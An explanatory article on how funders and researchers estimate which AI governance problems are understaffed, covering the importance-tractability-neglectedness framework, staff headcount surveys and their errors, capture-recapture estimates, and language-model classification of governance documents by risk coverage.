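# Methods for locating understaffed problems in AI governance

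## What makes a governance problem understaffed

AI governance is the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing and promoting them. Some of that work deals with catastrophic risk, the risk that misuse or loss of control of advanced AI causes very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. This work includes many smaller problems, such as how companies should report accidents, how one state could check that another is keeping to an agreement on AI, and who pays when an AI system causes damage. No central office assigns people to these problems, so a problem can have far more or far fewer people working on it than it needs.

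Funders look for understaffed problems to decide where their next grant would do the most good, job seekers to choose a career, and research managers at think tanks and universities to pick the next project for a small staff. Most of the concepts they use come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and from funders close to it, who first used the concepts to compare causes such as global health and housing policy.

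### Four claims that sound alike

A governance problem is understaffed if fewer people work on it than it warrants, given its importance and what more people could achieve. Someone who says a problem "needs people" may mean this, or may mean that few people work on it, that it receives little money, or that employers cannot hire the skills it needs. These last three claims are evidence of understaffing, but each can be true of a problem that has all the people it needs.

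A problem with only three people working on it may not be understaffed if the question is small. Unfilled vacancies point to a shortage of a particular skill at a particular salary, which can arise even where hundreds of people already work. An area with no vacancies may still be badly short of people because nobody has funded a post. Funding and staff numbers can also give different estimates of how crowded a problem is. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, treats $1 million a year and 10 full-time staff as the same level of crowdedness, and likewise $10 million and 100 staff, which works out to $100,000 a person. Where the two measures disagree, it scores the problem on whichever input is larger, so a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff counts as crowded because of its funding.

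The usual word for the gap, "neglectedness", makes the confusion worse. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) complained that some people use it to mean that few people are looking at an area, while others mean that the area should get more resources. He preferred "uncrowdedness" for the first meaning. Strictly, neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem, whatever its importance.

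Even the strict sense of "understaffed" has several parts. When Holden Karnofsky was choosing policy causes for the programme that became the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he considered separately the attention an area gets, the money interest groups spend on it and the money philanthropists spend on it. Karnofsky pointed out in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014) that an area can have a great deal of academic research and hardly any think-tank work. Someone who counts only professors will reach the opposite conclusion about such an area from someone who counts only lobbyists.

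Showing that a problem gets too little money takes different evidence from showing that it gets little. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, tuberculosis research gets about $800 million a year, which is not a small sum. But cancer research gets more than $80 billion, a hundred times as much, while cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths. The case that tuberculosis research is underfunded rests on comparing those two ratios.

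### The three-factor formula

The standard way to combine such considerations is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Karnofsky's early version had three criteria: how much good a small, medium or large policy victory would do, how likely victory was, and how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals. He claimed little precision for them. On importance, for instance, he thought his team could distinguish between enormous, reasonable and minor issues, but only with limited confidence.

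Cotton-Barratt turned the criteria into quantities in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted his version. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the definitions:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

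Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person, which is the quantity a funder or job seeker wants. The other terms cancel because "% of the problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, while "% increase in resources" is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness.

Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 50 units of good, that a 1% increase in staff solves 0.2% of the problem, and that 20 people work on it now. Adding one person increases the staff by 5%, which does 50 × 0.2 × 5 = 50 units of good. If 200 people already worked on the problem, adding one would increase the staff by only 0.5% and do 5 units of good.

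Tractability, the term people most often misread, is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. A problem can therefore be easy in the everyday sense and still have low tractability if the easy parts are done. 80,000 Hours asks what share of the problem a doubling of effort would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), that share might be 10% to 100% where progress is easy and about 1% where it is slow.

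None of the factors matters on its own. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024), an account of Open Philanthropy's methods by one of its managers, treats them as proxies for cost-effectiveness when nobody can estimate it directly. On that view, the absence of people working in an area is not enough reason to work in it.

The formal version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework came out of Cotton-Barratt's attempt, in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), to value research on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. He assumed that an extra dollar's chance of producing the solution is a constant divided by past spending, and multiplied this chance by the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. The benefit matched importance, the constant matched tractability, and one over past spending matched neglectedness. He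 took the match as some support for the framework, but it is weaker support than it looks because he had assumed the division by past spending at the start.

His worked example, on nuclear fusion, is more useful for anyone who counts people. He supposed $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today. In the simplified formula the expected return on a dollar is

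0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now change the inputs. If the same chance of success required 10,000 times today's spending, the logarithm would double and the return would fall to about $11. If annual spending turned out to be $15 billion, the return would fall to about $7. A hundredfold error about difficulty halves the answer, while a threefold error about existing effort cuts it to a third. This holds only where success is plausible at all. For a perpetual motion machine, or a law that no legislature will ever pass, the chance of success is close to zero and takes the whole product with it.

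### Logarithmic returns and a miscount

The framework works best when total returns grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Returns diminish because people tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving fewer good ones for later workers. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that returns follow this logarithmic pattern in fields made up of many dissimilar one-off problems. He gave the example of lobbying for a range of related policy changes, which is close to AI governance. His evidence came from other fields. For example, American drug approvals rose at about a constant rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially, as expected under logarithmic returns.

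The simple case takes two lines. Let n people work on an area, and let the total value of their work be

V = k · ln(n),

where k is a constant that combines importance and tractability. One more worker raises the total to k · ln(n + 1), a gain of k · ln(1 + 1/n), and for all but the smallest n this is close to

k/n.

Suppose the value of the work in an area is k ln(n), where n is the number of people working on it and k is a constant. One more person then adds about k/n, and the 1/n factor represents neglectedness. Doubling the staff always adds about 0.69k, whether the area grows from 10 people to 20 or from 40 to 80.

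If two areas have the same k, but one has 10 people and the other has 40, the next worker adds about k/10 in the smaller area and k/40 in the larger. A job seeker would therefore do about four times as much good in the smaller area. But if 20 more people were already working there uncounted, perhaps in a ministry or in a company that publishes nothing, the true count is 30. The next worker there then adds about k/30, which is a third of the first estimate and only about one and a third times as much as in the larger area.

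The same model gives "warrants" an exact meaning. Oehlsen describes how Open Philanthropy, in its global health work, tries to move money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. For staff, this means the next worker should be worth the same in every area. Under logarithmic returns, that happens when each area's headcount is proportional to its k. If two areas have equal k and 50 people between them, each should have 25, so an area with 10 is short by 15. The corrected count puts 30 people in that area and 70 in total, so each should have 35 and the shortfall drops to 5. But if the larger area had four times the k, the original split of 10 and 40 would have been right, and the smaller area would not have been understaffed.

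Cotton-Barratt's 2016 talk distinguishes a problem's absolute priority, which is how much total work it should get, from its marginal priority, which is how much one more person would add. An area that deserves most of a field's staff may already have them, so its marginal priority can be low. Job seekers and small funders mostly need to know the marginal priority.

Even a fourfold difference in headcount may not be enough to rank one problem above another. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten, and says it is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their total scores differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. The difference between 10 people and 40 is worth about 1.2 points, well below that threshold, so a modest difference in importance could reverse the ranking.

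The logarithm is an approximation, and it is least reliable for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. If value grew with the square root of n, the next worker in the area with 10 workers would be worth twice as much as in the area with 40, instead of four times. Finding the 20 missing people would then cut the estimate to 58% of its original value, rather than to a third.

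### Where the model fails

Sometimes a team achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. Suppose that designing a usable system for treaty inspections takes six people with different skills, and only two are working on it. Under the formula, a third person would add k/2, a large amount, but that person actually adds nothing unless three more join. The problem may therefore be an excellent opportunity for a funder who can pay for all four, but probably not for a job seeker who would arrive alone. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales but is unsure, because the first people to try a problem also learn whether it is worth more effort. For problems where returns stay constant or increase, the EA Forum's page points to a different framework by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, which replaces neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how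 existing work changes the value of additional work.

The formula also fails when the count is zero, because k/0 is undefined, and it gives absurdly large values when the count is very small. Unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that at least $1 million a year already goes to any problem, which equals 10 full-time staff on its scale. This rule is crude, but it stops an analyst from taking a failed search as evidence that a problem is understaffed.

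How understaffed a problem looks depends on how narrowly it is defined and which work is counted. Fewer people work on "liability for damage by AI agents in maritime insurance" than on "AI liability", but a narrower problem is usually less important too. An analyst who takes importance from the broad definition and headcount from the narrow one will overrate the problem. Headcounts can also miss work that helps with a problem without aiming at it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which few researchers try to prevent directly, though general biomedical research probably accounts for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours counts only the direct effort and lowers the problem's tractability score to allow for the indirect effort. An analyst who leaves out the indirect effort without such a correction will overrate the problem.

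The formula also treats workers as interchangeable, which is wrong when an area has nine policy generalists and no engineer. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018), a post on the same forum, warns that other people may have stayed away from a problem because they know something about it that the newcomer does not.

### The common procedure

Coefficient Giving starts investigating a possible cause with interviews and background reading on what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. Searches for gaps in AI governance use much the same steps, with another check at the end.

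1. Fix a list of problems. The analyst writes down what each problem includes before looking at any numbers, and keeps to that boundary throughout.
2. Estimate who works on each. The estimate may come from staff pages, publications, surveys or grants, and it is better as a range than as a single figure, because headcounts carry large errors.
3. Judge how many people each problem needs. This is the estimate of k, and it draws on expert opinion about importance and about what additional people would actually do. Many searches skip it and present the shortest column of names as the biggest gap.
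4. Check for unseen work. Karnofsky expected to find out only by going deeper whether ideas that look neglected from the outside really are. In AI governance the likeliest places to look are governments and companies, whose staff may work on a problem for years without publishing anything about it.

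## Counting organizations and their staff

The most direct way to estimate how many people work on a problem is to list the organizations that work on it and count their staff. The result is a headcount map, a table of organizations with an estimate of how many people at each work on a given area. These estimates are usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the amount of work one full-time person does, so two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on AI policy count as one FTE.

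An analyst builds the map in six steps:

1. Write an inclusion rule, which states what an organization must do to get onto the list.
2. Search for organizations that meet the rule.
3. Estimate how many people each one employs.
4. Estimate what share of their time goes to the topic.
5. Put each organization in a category.
6. Multiply staff by share for every organization and add up the products.

Deciding whom to include and how much of their time to count can change the total more than miscounting staff. In 2022 Stephen McAleese published a count of people working to reduce existential risk from AI, including 93 non-technical researchers. One reader argued that this figure should be about 55, largely because many of the people listed worked on other things. McAleese had counted ten researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.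 Both could see the same staff page, but the reader had heard that well under ten of CSET's staff worked on safety. McAleese kept his figure of ten, replying that CSET had issued more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance.

### McAleese's count of 2025

McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He divided AI safety into technical work, such as research on how models reach their answers, and non-technical work, such as governance, policy and advocacy. He searched for organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles what it finds, and then visited the organizations' websites himself. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and each organization's publications, and called the final figure "an intuitive guess".

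He listed 45 non-technical organizations with 489 FTEs and 70 technical ones with 645. The total is about 1,100, up from about 400 in his 2022 estimate. Non-technical staff grew faster than technical staff, from about 100 to about 500.

Adding up the rows of the non-technical table by category gives this:

| Category | Organizations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 |
| Research | 17 | 161 |
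| Advocacy | 9 | 79 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 |
| Whistleblower support | 1 | 5 |
| Watchdog | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 489 |

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps implement the EU's AI Act, accounts for 50 of the 489 FTEs, about a tenth of the total and more than a fifth of the governance category. McAleese's guess about how many of its officials work on safety therefore affects the total more than his guesses about the ten smallest organizations combined.

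The categories are of little use for finding an understaffed niche. There is no row for incident reporting, for example, or for checking that states comply with an AI treaty. McAleese gave each organization one label, so all 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, count as "governance" whatever they study. Whistleblower support has a row only because one organization does nothing else. If five general-purpose institutes each had three people working on incident reporting, the table would not show that 15 people work on it, so a niche can look empty merely because no organization specializes in it.

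Estimates for small categories are also less accurate than those for large ones. Suppose that each of McAleese's figures is typically off by 50%, in either direction, and that the errors are independent. When he adds the figures, some overestimates cancel some underestimates. The typical error of a sum is the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors, which is about 49 people, or 10% of the total, for his 45 organizations. For the nine advocacy groups it is 16 people, or 20%. Whistleblower support has only one organization, so its error stays at 50%. A map can therefore be accurate enough to show that the whole field has hundreds of people rather than thousands, but not to compare two niches of five people each.

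### What readers corrected

An error of 50% is a fair guess, judging by the corrections in the comments on the post, some from people who worked at the organizations concerned.

| Organization | McAleese's figure | Corrected figure | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 10 and 40, in separate rows | 30, in one row | Entered twice |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 10 | about 18 | Incomplete staff count |
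| Google DeepMind, technical safety | 30 | more than 40 | Estimated from research output |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 25 | about 6 | Most staff work on other subjects |

The easiest error to fix was a double entry for Apart Research, which the EA Forum version of McAleese's post lists with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. A reader of the LessWrong version asked whether this was deliberate, perhaps to separate core staff from volunteers. McAleese answered that it was a mistake, merged the rows and revised the technical total in his summary to 629. The total at the foot of the table is still 645. The original rows add up to 649, but the printed total leaves out the last two rows.

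The Leverhulme correction came from a staff member, who thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, which would reduce its count from 25 FTEs to about 6. The same person expected a similar overcount at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI that has 15 FTEs in the table. McAleese said he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organization and might have set some of them too high.

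That row also shows how a change in the counting rule can look like growth. In 2022, after an argument with a reader about who counted, McAleese settled on about 4 people at the Leverhulme Centre. The 2025 table lists 25, which is 21 more, but if the staff member's estimate is right, about 19 of those 21 mainly work on something else.

A researcher at CHAI objected more broadly that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organizations, a smaller group than everyone who works on AI safety. Many academics do such work without using the label or belonging to an organization that does. The researcher accepted that some staff at the listed organizations work on other things, but expected the missing people to outnumber them. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who thinks of herself as a language model specialist and splits her time between ordinary performance tests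 and methods for making models safer. His table would leave her out entirely, and he considered adding an "other" row for such people.

The same critic found many Chinese groups missing from the technical list, including some that use the word "safety" in their English names. He also suggested looking at American university centres that call their work "responsible AI". An English search for "AI safety" finds few groups that publish in another language or prefer another term. A funder who relied on such a search could easily conclude that hardly anyone in China works on a problem when several institutes there do.

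Coverage of companies is uneven too. The non-technical table lists 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but omits Anthropic, which also employs policy staff. McAleese promised to include more of the leading AI companies. Readers were also surprised by how few technical safety researchers he counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He replied that he had used published research agendas and papers and had counted teams that work on safety full-time. He accepted that this could miss many employees who work on safety only some of the time.

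One LessWrong commenter compared McAleese's 2022 and 2025 data to estimate how many people the count misses. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but in his 2025 data the figure for that year is more than 100. The commenter suggested that each new edition had added people who were already in the field, and that the true current number was therefore probably 50% to 100% higher than the count. McAleese attributed part of the change to a difference in method. In the 2022 model, each organization started with one person and grew steadily, while in the 2025 model it has its present staff from the beginning, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This method inflates the early years but isn't evidence of omissions today, so the commenter's estimate is probably too pessimistic. However, some of the organizations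 added to the newer list already existed in 2022, so part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from better searching.

A separate indicator does support rapid growth. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. The tag is easy to add, and people who study privacy or bias use it as well as those who study catastrophic risk, but the count doesn't depend on anyone's list of organizations.

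Later writers have reused the table without these qualifications. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, still gives the size of the field as 45 organizations and about 500 people. It compares this with the 3,907 non-governmental organizations that the UN's climate convention has admitted as observers. The comparison exaggerates a real gap, because a group can become a climate observer without employing anyone full-time on climate, while McAleese looked for organizations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it. The essay also reports that, to its author's knowledge, fewer than five core AI safety organizations spend any of their time on the UN. This is useful to a job seeker, but the table has no column for it, and the author knows it from working in that area.

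### Researchers and advocates

Another count from 2025 addressed a narrower question, so it required stricter rules. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, wanted to know how many people in American AI governance do research and how many try to persuade politicians. He went through the public websites of the organizations he knew, checked some people on LinkedIn, and counted only those whose biography or profile showed that they worked on AI governance.

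Green-Lowe classified most staff by job title. He counted a "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He split managers between research and advocacy according to the staff they supervised, or evenly if he couldn't tell. He split support staff in proportion to the organization's mix of research and advocacy, and counted people as half-time if AI governance seemed to be only part of their job. He described these as snap judgments.

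His exclusions were extensive:

- government employees, because they are not supposed to advocate for particular policies
- professors with no explicit tie to a policy institute, research institute or advocacy group
- most students, technical researchers, and staff of organizations that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences
- people who want to leave decisions about AI entirely to individual companies
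- organizations outside the United States, apart from staff whose titles showed that they worked on American policy
- the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI
- the 10 staff of his own organization, which had lost most of its hope of funding

This left 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. Green-Lowe was confident that, under his rules, the true ratio lay between 3 and 4.

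The ratio depends on the counting rules, however. If all ten people at the Center for AI Policy had counted as advocates, it would have been about 3.1. He left out Epoch AI to be cautious, and counting its staff as researchers would have raised the ratio to 4.0. He also noted that three British organizations, GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk, had 64 research posts between them and did much work that applied to the United States. Including those posts raises the ratio to 4.8. Researchers outnumber advocates in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the exact ratio.

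Those British figures also allow a rare comparison, because Green-Lowe and McAleese counted the same organizations in the same year. Green-Lowe counted 32 research posts at GovAI, and McAleese counted 40 people. Their figures for the Center on Long-Term Risk were 12 and 5. They nearly agreed on the size of Apollo Research, at 20 and 19, but Green-Lowe cited it as an example of governance research, while McAleese listed it in his technical table, under tests of AI models. A funder who used one source for governance and the other for technical work would count Apollo twice or not at all.

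Counting people by job title causes a different error, because many researchers also brief officials. To correct for this, Green-Lowe supposed that about 200 researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it per hour as full-time advocates. That takes 20 FTEs away from research and adds the equivalent of 10 to advocacy, which leaves roughly 180 in research and 65 in advocacy, or almost 3 to 1. He thought even this gave researchers too much credit, since part-timers get little practice and a paper on an institute's website usually reaches no one with the power to act on it. The 10% is a guess, though, and nobody has published time records to check it against.

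Outsiders also can't check the list, because Green-Lowe withheld the names of the people and organizations. All the information was public, but some groups present themselves as mainstream think tanks and prefer not to appear on a list of people worried about AI catastrophe. He offered to show the list case by case to people with a legitimate reason to see it. This discretion also lowers the count, because a researcher at a national security institute whose biography never mentions AI governance isn't included.

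Whether research or advocacy is understaffed depends on the value of each kind of work as well as on the headcount ratio. Under the logarithmic model, one more researcher adds r/202.5 and one more advocate adds a/55.75, where r and a are the values of the constant k for research and advocacy. If r and a are equal, the next advocate is worth 3.6 times as much as the next researcher. If r is 3.6 times a, the two are worth the same, and the field already has the right mix.

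Green-Lowe argues that advocacy deserves the larger share because research supports advocacy as surveying supports building. One full-time surveyor makes everyone else more productive on a site with 1,000 workers, but takes up half the crew on a site with two. With fewer than 60 advocates to use their findings, he thinks 200 researchers are too many. He would move as many of them as possible into advocacy and have the rest write things advocates can use, and he drew up a catalogue of policy ideas that nobody was promoting. In the 2026 essay, CeSIA's head accepts the figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate and proposes something closer to one advocate per researcher, or even three. Applied to Green-Lowe's 258 people, equal numbers would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy, and three advocates per researcher would mean moving about 138.

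The support-work argument holds only if advocates are the main users of research. Civil servants who draft rules, standards bodies and company policy teams can also use it directly, and Green-Lowe's counting rules exclude everyone in government. If several hundred officials use the research, researchers serve a much larger group than the 56 people in his table. He answers that officials seldom read such papers unless someone puts the findings in front of them. He reports that in December 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. This is good evidence that simple facts weren't reaching officials, but weaker evidence about the right number of researchers, because the same meetings might have gone better with a well-researched bill to hand over.

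Both Green-Lowe and CeSIA's head ran organizations that would gain from a shift of money towards advocacy, and CeSIA's head tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The essay also applies the ratio too broadly by suggesting that only about a fifth of the 500 people in the worldwide count do advocacy. A fifth is close to what Green-Lowe's figures imply for the United States (1 in 4.6), but he excludes government staff, whom McAleese's table includes. Under McAleese's own categories, 79 of 489 people, or 16%, work in advocacy.

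### Estimating what the list missed

Corrections from readers reveal missing organizations one at a time, but comparing the list with a second one lets researchers estimate the total number missing, including those on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later checking what fraction of a new catch is marked.

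Let N be the unknown number of organizations, n₁ the number on one list, n₂ the number on another, and m the number on both. If the second list is independent of the first, the fraction of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n₂, should be about the same as the fraction of all organizations that appear on the first, n₁/N. Setting the fractions equal and solving gives

N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

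McAleese did part of this calculation in 2022. He compared the 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" with his list of organizations, found about 8 people who worked elsewhere, and added 10 people to his total as "other". But those figures suggest that his list covered only about 82% of such people. With about 90 people at the listed organizations, the formula gives 90 × 45 / 37, or about 109, which implies that about 20 people were missing. The 10 people he added accounted for those he had seen on Google Scholar but for hardly anyone who was on neither list. A similar check of the 300 profiles that carried the tag in 2025 would test the newer table with little effort.

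For organizations, a second list exists at AISafety.com. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the announcement of the site's map, describes 16 categories, a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, and a procedure by which users suggest additions and corrections. On 25 March 2026 the map had 31 entries with governance as their first or only category. Of these, 18 also appear among the 45 organizations in McAleese's published non-technical table. The formula gives

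N = 45 × 31 / 18 ≈ 78,

so the table would have about 58% of the organizations, with 33 missing. The estimate moves a good deal with small changes in the overlap. Three more matches would bring it down to 66, and three fewer would raise it to 93.

The estimate also assumes that McAleese's search worked equally well for every kind of non-technical organization, which it did not. The map has another 16 entries with advocacy as their first or only category, and only two of them, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, are in his table. When these 16 are included, 20 of 47 entries match and the estimate rises to about 106. Many of the missing advocacy groups are small or new, and McAleese might have left some of them out deliberately. Still, a reader who took the nine advocacy groups in his table as a full list would greatly underestimate how many there are.

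The names of the missing organizations are at least as useful as their number. The map includes the Institute for Law & AI, the Center for Law & AI Risk, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Legal Safety Lab, but McAleese's published table has no organization devoted to law. A funder who used only that table to decide whether legal work on AI risk needed people would have found no organizations devoted to it. Large groups are missing too, such as the part of the RAND Corporation that studies global and emerging risks, so multiplying the 33 missing organizations by an average staff size would not give a reliable headcount.

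Some differences between two lists make N too high. An organization founded between September 2025 and March 2026 could appear only on the later list, and the formula counts it as one that McAleese overlooked. An unnoticed name change has the same effect. For example, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and an analyst who matched only names could count it twice. Different inclusion rules also inflate N, because the formula counts an organization that the first analyst found and rejected as one he never found.

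Dependence between the lists biases the estimate in the other direction, and is probably the larger problem. McAleese thanked a manager of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, for sharing data on organizations. The AISafety.com map relies on suggestions from users, most of whom presumably belong to the same community. Both lists are therefore likely to include the organizations this community knows well and miss the ones it doesn't know. This makes the overlap m larger than it would be for independent lists, and since m is the denominator, N comes out too low.

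An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 200 organizations work on a problem. The community knows 100 of them well, while the other 100 are university departments, foreign institutes and trade bodies that use different words for what they do. Two analysts each find 80% of the well-known organizations and 10% of the others, so each lists 80 + 10 = 90. On average the two lists share 64 well-known organizations (80% of 80% of 100) and one of the others (10% of 10% of 100), so m is 65. The formula gives 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125, which is 75 too few even though the two lists share most of their entries.

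Lists can also depend on one another directly. *Interactive AI Governance Map* built on an earlier AI safety map and a spreadsheet of funders, so comparing it with either source would mostly show how much its makers had copied. The same problem affects totals. In 2022, both 80,000 Hours and an official introduction to effective altruism put the number of people working on AI risk at about 300, though 80,000 Hours gave a range of 100 to 1,500. Because both drew on a database called AI Watch, their agreement was no evidence that the figure was right. According to one reader, the database omitted GovAI, among others.

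A better second list comes from people who had no reason to consult the first. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, which was still a test version in 2026, aims to cover unions, investors, journalists, state legislatures and civil rights groups as well as AI safety organizations, although it too depends on contributions from the public. Records of who answered a consultation are even more independent of the first list. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance drew 1,534 written submissions, according to a count by CeSIA's head, and sending one did not require an introduction from anyone in AI safety. However, most organizations on such a list work on something else. The analyst has to apply the inclusion rule to every one of them before using the formula, or N will include hundreds of groups with no interest in catastrophic risk.

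Even fully independent lists cannot account for people who have no chance of appearing on any of them. An official on a classified project, or an employee on an AI company's unannounced team, is not counted in n₁, n₂ or m, so N does not include them either.

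## Mapping what papers, laws and policies cover

A second way to estimate how much work goes into a problem is to count what people produce. A coverage map classifies papers, laws or policies by topic and shows which topics few of them address. It can include work by some of the people whom a list of organizations misses. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted machine learning papers and found 954 on safety for 2026. Only 150 of them involved an organization or funder from the dedicated AI safety field, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. A headcount map of those organizations would leave out the people who wrote most of the 2026 papers.

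An analyst makes a coverage map in five steps:

1. Choose a body of documents, such as federal laws or the papers from one conference.
2. Choose a taxonomy, the list of topics that will form the rows of the map.
3. Classify each document, by hand or with a language model.
4. Have a second person or model classify a sample, and measure how often the two agree.
5. Look for the rows with few documents.

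### The AGORA classification

The main example for governance is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*. Its documents come from AGORA (the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive), a collection of laws, regulations and standards that CSET maintains through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The current map uses a 23 March 2026 snapshot of more than 1,000 documents, most of them American.

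The rows are 24 kinds of AI risk from the initiative's own taxonomy. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, and 2 means it mentions the risk briefly but gives no specific measures. A score of 3, or "good coverage", means it describes governance measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph.

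The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists five risks that documents cover least often: AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting with one another, for example by colluding), devaluation of human work and creativity, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Security weaknesses in AI systems, unreliability and loss of privacy are among the most covered.

Detailed counts are available for part of the archive. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the same scores for 684 US federal documents, both proposed and enacted. These are their figures for the risks closest to catastrophe, with two others for comparison:

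| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 251 | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
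| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The ranking depends on which column the analyst uses. Competitive dynamics gets twice as many mentions as dangerous capabilities, but almost the same number of documents cover each in detail. Cyberattacks and weapons get fewer mentions than either but more good coverage. The order hardly changes at the bottom of the table, so the finding that federal documents neglect multi-agent risks and the concentration of power does not depend on which level of coverage the analyst counts.

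An appendix to the paper swaps the definition of cyberattacks and weapons with that of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". This may be only a printing error, but if the definitions were also swapped when the model classified the documents, the figures of 112 and 48 listed for cyberattacks and weapons would belong to fraud.

AGORA also leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about it, such as general rules on negligence or banking. According to *Introducing AGORA*, coverage at launch in July 2024 was especially thorough for US federal laws enacted between 2020 and 2023. A thin row therefore means that few AI-specific documents, mostly American ones, deal with a risk. Other countries may have dealt with it, or a US statute that never mentions AI may cover it.

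### How far to trust the classification

Checking 1,000 documents for 24 risks takes 24,000 judgments, so the MIT team used a language model. People can code smaller collections in finer detail. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), researchers tagged passages in each document line by line, using an adapted version of AGORA's categories. They flagged uncertain cases for the team to discuss, and an editor checked samples.

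*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot for the MIT map. CSET, two of whose researchers took part, reports that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Claude. That is a very small sample for this purpose. If the team had drawn the documents at random from the federal set, the chance that any of them mentioned multi-agent risks would have been about 8%. The MIT team says a systematic validation study is still under way.

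Measured agreement for the same 24 risks comes from a different set of documents. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. A language model marked whether each passage in the companies' documents acknowledged a risk, and people independently coded a random sample. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which two coders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa between the model and a human ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, and between two humans from 0.43 to 0.72, so the model did at least as well as a second person.

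Deciding which risk a passage concerned was harder. The study measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one coder picks privacy, security and fraud, and the other picks privacy, security and misinformation, they share two labels out of four and score 0.5. Agreement between the model and a human ranged from 0.51 to 0.76, and agreement between two humans from 0.48 to 0.64. The rows of a coverage map depend on these risk labels, and human coders often disagree about them.

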